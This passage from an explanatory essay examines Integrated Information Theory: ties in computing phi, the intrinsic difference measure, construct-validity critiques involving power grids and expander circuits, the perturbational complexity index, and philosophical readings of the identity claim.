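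They then recalculated ten published values, including one from their own earlier work. Only the photodiode had a single possible value. A three-unit model of the yeast cell cycle had 244, from 0 to 0.83 bits, and its investigators had published one of them, 0.09. For three of the ten systems, the value could be either zero or positive. The standard software had hidden the problem by picking the largest tied set, or the first on its list when several were equally large.

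Hanson and Walker blame the exclusion postulate, because it requires a single candidate to be selected, even though several may tie mathematically. Moon had proposed that when causes tie, none of them counts, since removing any one would leave the mechanism's irreducibility unchanged. That rule always produces a unique value, but the value is zero for the AND–OR pair, whose gates plainly combine information from different sources.

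Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, so a brain would have them too. This argument is unsound because it assumes there are at most n² ways to distribute n equal units of probability among n states. When n = 4, that limit is 16, but there are 35 ways. Nobody knows how often ties would matter in something the size of a brain.

Their results concern IIT 3.0, and Tononi's group has since replaced the measure. In *Mechanism Integrated Information* (2021) the group used a quantity called the intrinsic difference, which it says is the only one that satisfies its requirements:

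ID = max over x of p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The 2008 formula adds up a term like this for every state x, while the new one keeps only the largest term. Here p(x) is the probability of a state given the mechanism, and q(x) is its probability without the mechanism's influence. The group derived the formula from three conditions. The mechanism must raise the probability of a state above chance, the measure must concern one specific state, and it must not separate signal from noise in that state.

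The last condition makes a large difference. If one unit copies another correctly 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%, the older sum is about 0.19 bits and the intrinsic difference is about 0.44. Adding a second unit that behaves like a fair coin doesn't change the older sum, because an observer can ignore the coin. But it halves the intrinsic difference, to about 0.22, because each joint state is now half as probable. The group thinks that a mechanism inside the system, unlike an observer, cannot separate the noise from the rest of its input.

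A uniqueness proof improves on choosing a formula by taste. Earlier versions used different measures of the distance between distributions, and Hanson and Walker doubt that facts about what experience is like could ever decide between them. But the proof starts from the three conditions, which are bridging premises in mathematical form. A person can agree that her experience exists for itself without having a view on how noise should affect a measure. The proof also settles only how to compare two sets of probabilities, not how to correct for the sizes of the parts when comparing cuts or whether to cap phi. Ties could still matter in IIT 4.0, which adds up irreducibility values, because the relations in a cause–effect structure depend on which units each cause and effect includes.

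According to Barrett and colleagues (2026), it still needs to be proved that IIT's algorithm is the only one consistent with its axioms. They also describe a prior obstacle. The calculation requires the probability of a system's next state given only its present state, but for many ways of dividing a brain into units and time steps, the next state also depends on earlier states. In those cases, replacing one part's present state with random noise leaves that part's past unspecified, so the calculation has no definite answer. Assigning equal probability to every possible history does not always help, because the result may not converge as the history gets longer.

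### Attempts to supply the missing link

Chis-Ciure (2022), in *The Transcendental Deduction of Integrated Information Theory*, tries to connect the axioms and postulates through a common source. On this analysis, IIT rests on nine fundamental concepts, or "categories", which theorists use to formulate the axioms, the postulates and the identity claim. "Transcendental deduction" is Immanuel Kant's term for an argument that people are entitled to use a concept, rather than a logical deduction. Chis-Ciure also separates the postulates as concepts from their mathematical versions. This distinction is useful because ties and choices of formula are mathematical problems, while the bacterium is a conceptual one.

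The common source explains why the postulates parallel the axioms, but it gives less reason to think the postulates are true. Someone can apply the concept of unity to both an experience and a network without showing that the experience can be unified only if the network is. At most, the argument would show that anyone who thinks about the substrate in IIT's terms has to think of it as unified.

In a 2023 paper, Negro argued that no method of inference leads from the axioms to a single set of postulates unless IIT's supporters add assumptions about what consciousness is. He suggested taking these assumptions from Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does, and that consciousness, or something from which it arises, belongs to what matter is in itself. If causal structure is the outward description of experience, we can reasonably expect each essential property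 of experience to have a causal counterpart.

Russellian monism would give IIT's supporters a way to connect all the axioms to the postulates, but the theory would then depend on a disputed metaphysical view rather than only on what nobody can doubt. It also fits poorly with IIT 4.0, which gives intrinsic physical properties no role beyond the table of transitions. Even a Russellian monist who expects experience to have some causal counterpart would need a separate argument that the counterpart is the system with the most phi.

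## Does phi measure consciousness or only integration?

Even if Tononi's group proved that only one formula fits the postulates, phi might still measure something other than consciousness. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A written arithmetic test can give consistent scores and still mostly measure reading ability, if weak readers misunderstand the questions. Merker and colleagues assessed phi's construct validity by examining its formal properties, its relation to key aspects of consciousness and whether it rises and falls with consciousness in practice. They concluded that phi measures how effectively information is transferred across a whole network of differentiated parts.

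### Power grids, work groups and expander graphs

For phi to be high, the parts of a system must be able to take many different combinations of states, and what happens in one part must affect the others. Many networks besides brains seem to meet both conditions. In a power grid, generators and substations do different jobs, and a failure in one region quickly changes the load in others. Merker and colleagues also list gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. If all of these have high phi, they argue, then phi measures a property that brains share with other efficient networks, and the identity claim wrongly equates that property with experience. They object that IIT's supporters accept that such systems are conscious when they should treat this result as evidence against the theory.

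The argument assumes that power grids are not conscious, which nobody can check. A supporter of IIT can reply that people have no reliable intuitions about grids. But then the grid's high phi doesn't support the theory either, and supporters must defend the identity claim on other grounds.

One group of researchers has used a version of phi for a purpose unrelated to experience. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, applied this formula to records of people and computers:

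φ = Σ H(Mₖ at t₀ | Mₖ at t₁) − H(X at t₀ | X at t₁)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term adds up the uncertainty about each part's earlier state, given only that part's later state. The second term is the uncertainty about the whole system's earlier state, given the whole system's later state. If all four states are equally common, the mutually copying pair again scores 2 bits.

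Engel and Malone recorded who was communicating at each moment in four-person work groups. Groups with higher phi scored higher (r = 0.37) on collective intelligence, a measure of how well a group performs across many tasks. Groups of Wikipedia editors with higher phi produced better articles. Phi also rose over six years in samples of internet traffic with a constant number of machines. Engel and Malone suggest using phi to measure group collaboration, whether or not it also measures consciousness. The correlation for work groups is modest, accounting for about 14% of the variation, and they accept that a simpler measure might predict performance equally well. Their formula also relies on what a group happened to do, whereas under IIT, an investigator must establish what the system would do from every possible state.

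The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more extreme case in a 2014 blog post, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as a *reductio ad absurdum*. He looked for systems that have enormous phi but do nothing anyone would associate with a mind. One was a circuit of simple logic gates wired as an expander graph, a network in which each node has few connections but any cut into two large parts severs many connections. A straight cut down the middle of a square grid of 10,000 gates severs only 100 connections. In an expander of that size, even the least damaging cut into halves can sever a thousand or more, and this number grows in proportion to the number of gates. Since phi depends on the least damaging cut, an engineer could raise phi without limit by adding gates. Such circuits are useful for correcting errors in data, but according to the identity claim, a large enough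 one would be more conscious than any human being.

Tononi accepted much of this. He replied that intuition is a poor guide and that even a plain grid of gates, if large enough, could have an experience, perhaps one resembling empty space. Under the 2026 revision of phi by Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, Aaronson's circuit has a phi of zero, because its gates never make errors and the new cap sets phi to zero for any perfectly deterministic system. But the cap doesn't exclude gates that occasionally misfire, so an expander circuit built from them could raise the same objection.

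### The exclusion defence

Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022) replied in the lead commentary, *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, that Merker's group had misrepresented the theory. They argued that a substrate of consciousness must satisfy all the postulates, including exclusion, so a differentiated and integrated system is still not conscious if an overlapping system has more phi.

On this basis Tononi and colleagues deny that societies are conscious. They also deny that a conventional digital computer would have a mind like ours, even if it ran a perfect simulation of a human brain. Phi depends on how the hardware's components affect one another, and in an ordinary computer these components form many small systems instead of one large, highly integrated one. The result could be different for a machine with different hardware.

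Tononi and colleagues also reject the description of phi as information transfer, and they are right that it is inaccurate. Information transfer requires a signal to travel from one place to another. Phi concerns what a system's units, in their current state, specify about the system's causes and effects, and inactive units can contribute. A grid whose gates are all off transfers nothing, yet it can have high phi. A critic can still object by describing phi as a measure of irreducible causal influence and asking why that should be experience.

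The exclusion defence depends on knowing which system has the most phi, and nobody can establish that without calculating phi. A network of n units contains 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets. For three units that is 7, but for 300 it is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An investigator would also have to consider the ways of cutting each set. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) reports that researchers can calculate phi only for very small model systems.

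Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT requires a search over every way of dividing a system into units, time steps and states, and that nobody has investigated how to conduct it. A faster computer would therefore not be enough to calculate phi. A neuron, for example, can be one unit or many smaller ones. IIT also starts by giving every possible state the same probability, which is impossible for a quantity that varies continuously without definite limits, such as a neuron's voltage. Investigators could sort the voltage into a finite number of bands, but it is uncertain whether phi would stay finite as the bands got narrower.

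Tononi's group cannot show by calculation that a person's cortex is a maximum of phi, nor can Merker's group show that a power grid is one. The defence is more plausible for societies, because each member's brain is an obvious rival for the maximum. A power grid has no such rival, and its maximum might be the whole grid, a control circuit or even a single component.

Exclusion also does little to reduce the number of conscious things. If the grid as a whole is not a substrate, IIT implies that smaller systems within it are, or that it belongs to a larger one. Barrett and colleagues describe substrates of consciousness as tiling space and time without gaps or overlaps. Most of these substrates would have only the faintest experience, and Tononi's group calls them "ontological dust". Barrett and colleagues do not think this form of panpsychism counts against IIT, since every other account of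 consciousness also has implausible consequences. They suggest that people who dislike the label could call the faint cases "proto-consciousness". That would change what the word "consciousness" covers, but under the identity claim these substrates would still have experiences.

### Does brain complexity track consciousness or memory?

Tononi and colleagues hold that researchers should first validate IIT in humans, who can report their experiences, and only then extend it to systems that cannot. Scientists often accept surprising predictions from a theory that has succeeded elsewhere, so the implication that a power grid is conscious would not by itself refute IIT. But the human evidence would have to support the parts of the theory that lead to this implication.

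The main evidence comes from the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Investigators activate a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. They convert the recording into a table of 1s and 0s showing which areas responded and when, then use a compression algorithm to measure how much varied information it contains. A response scores high only if it spreads widely and differs from area to area.

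In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a threshold using 150 people, some healthy and others with brain injuries but able to communicate. The conscious condition included people who were awake and people who reported experiences during dreaming sleep or ketamine anaesthesia. The unconscious condition consisted of people who woke from deep sleep or other kinds of anaesthesia with nothing to report. A score of 0.31 separated the two conditions without error. The team then tested 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the threshold. So did 9 of the 43 in a vegetative state, who show no such signs.

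Merker and colleagues think that differentiation and integration make the waking cortex work efficiently and help it consolidate memories. To store an event, the cortex must combine activity from many specialised areas. If so, the perturbational complexity index (PCI) could be high in waking people because their brains are ready to store memories, even if consciousness depends on something else. In *Measures of differentiation and integration* (2022), Massimini, Sarasso and colleagues reply that this is inconsistent with the literature, because such measures don't always track cortical performance and memory consolidation but can still indicate a capacity for experience.

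The ketamine results support Massimini's group's view that PCI does not just measure the ability to respond. People under ketamine do not respond to the world, yet their PCI stays high and they describe vivid dreams afterwards. It is harder to rule out that PCI tracks the ability to form memories. People can only describe dreams they remember, so someone who dreamed but remembered nothing would be classed as unconscious. Midazolam, one of the anaesthetics used in this research, is known to prevent people from forming memories. The minimally conscious patients are better evidence, because doctors identified them by their behaviour at the time rather than by later recall. If these patients form memories poorly, their high scores count against the memory hypothesis, but the study did not establish whether they do.

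If PCI does track consciousness in human brains, that would support a link between consciousness and both information and integration. But Barrett and colleagues note that it would fit the "weak" version of IIT as well as the identity claim, and arguably global workspace theory too. PCI does not test whether the conscious system is the one with maximal phi, and in their view it represents at most two of the six axioms. They still credit IIT with the index, which they doubt anyone would have developed without some version of the theory.

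They also object to calling PCI an approximation of phi. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path because physicists can calculate how far its result may differ from Einstein's. Gross domestic product is a proxy for living standards because it is informative about them, but no formula connects the two. PCI is also a proxy, because phi has no definite value for a brain and nobody can say how far PCI is from it. A proxy may also differ completely from phi. Engel and Malone's formula would give zero for a grid whose gates always stay off, because there is no uncertainty about its past, but IIT 4.0 can give the same grid a very high Φ.

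The proxies also differ from one another. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight units, and no two gave consistently similar results. One proxy's success in the clinic therefore doesn't show that another proxy, or phi itself, would also succeed.

### Does more phi mean more consciousness?

IIT 4.0 defines Φ as the quantity of consciousness, but Barrett and colleagues argue that a high Φ need not mean "more consciousness" in the ordinary sense. Φ applies to a system at one moment. They suggest describing a state such as wakefulness or anaesthesia with several quantities, including the average Φ over time, how much the cause–effect structure changes and how complex its shape is.

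Barrett and colleagues answer Aaronson with the example of a flat grid of inactive gates. The grid's Φ grows without limit as gates are added, but the contents of its experience would never change and, on Haun and Tononi's account, would be only an empty expanse. The grid would have a high average Φ but no variation and minimal complexity. Barrett and colleagues conclude that its consciousness would be minimal however large it became, although they accept that any consciousness in such a grid may seem counterintuitive.

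This answer is less effective against Aaronson's example. An expander is not a flat grid, so there is no reason to expect its experience to resemble empty space, and a circuit correcting errors changes state as it runs. The answer also gives up part of Tononi's claim. If a system can have an enormous quantity of consciousness and still be only minimally conscious, "quantity" no longer means what most people would expect. Barrett and colleagues themselves say it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures. They also doubt that any set of quantities from the cause–effect structure could cover the sense of self, awareness of one's own thinking and the capacity to suffer. Φ therefore has a construct validity problem even for researchers sympathetic to IIT, because they cannot test whether it measures the right thing until someone specifies what that thing is.

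### Other readings of phi and the identity

In a 2022 commentary, the philosophers Hugh Desmond and Philippe Huneman proposed that measures of integration are better read as measures of agency. On their account, an organism has a goal if a single aim explains how it responds to many circumstances with many behaviours. An animal keeping warm, for example, may react to wind, rain or nightfall by moving, shivering or huddling with others. The goal links the circumstances to the behaviours, as the knot of a bow tie links its two sides. An observer can identify this pattern from outside without having to explain how a feeling arises from it.

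Agency is easier to define than experience, but it does not match phi well. Desmond and Huneman describe agency as a pattern connecting an organism to its environment, whereas IIT treats everything outside the substrate as background. Aaronson's circuit could also have high phi without pursuing any goal. Desmond and Huneman's proposal is more promising for measures designed to include the environment than for phi.

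Velmans (2022), in *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology*, agrees with Merker's group that phi measures network efficiency. He says that efficiency and consciousness are doubly dissociated, meaning each can occur without the other. His examples are transport and economic systems, which are efficient without having a unified consciousness, and the efficient unconscious processing in human minds. Both show efficiency without consciousness, so they bear only on whether integration is sufficient for consciousness, not whether it is necessary. Tononi's group can reply that unconscious processing occurs outside the set of neurons with maximal phi, although it can't confirm this by calculation.

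Velmans goes further and argues that no functional measure could explain why consciousness exists at all. He applies this to Rudrauf and Williford's projective geometry, since a guided missile can compute its position in a landscape without being conscious, and geometry does not describe the taste of coffee. If consciousness had appeared only when some function reached a critical level, nothing would explain why that function produced it. He prefers the view that consciousness has existed in some form since the beginning of the universe and became more complex along with matter. This view doesn't have to explain how consciousness first appeared, but it treats the existence of consciousness as a basic fact.

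Tononi's group could accept much of this, since it starts from experience and does not claim that phi produces it. Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that the identity need not be purely physical. On a Russellian reading, phi could be a network property, as Merker's group says, and still measure consciousness, because causal structure would be experience described from the outside. But any physical quantity can be read this way, so the reading makes the identity claim coherent without giving a reason to choose phi.

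IIT 4.0 takes the more radical position that only experience exists for itself and that the physical is what an observer can establish by manipulating things and watching the results. In *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* (2023), Ignacio Cea, Niccolò Negro and Camilo Miguel Signorelli argue that this idealism conflicts with the theory's realism about a world outside anyone's experience. An investigator working out which systems are conscious starts with units that affect one another whether or not anyone perceives them. If only conscious systems exist in the full sense, it is unclear in what sense those units exist before the investigator knows which of them belong to a conscious system.

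In *A call for comparing theories of consciousness and data sharing*, Eagleman and colleagues (2022) grant that some of the criticisms have merit but consider it premature to discard IIT. They want researchers to test the competing theories independently on shared data. Such tests could compare the theories' predictions about human brains, including whether the perturbational complexity index (PCI) tracks experience or memory. The tests could not show whether a power grid is conscious, and they would favour the identity claim over weak IIT only if the two made different predictions about the same brain.
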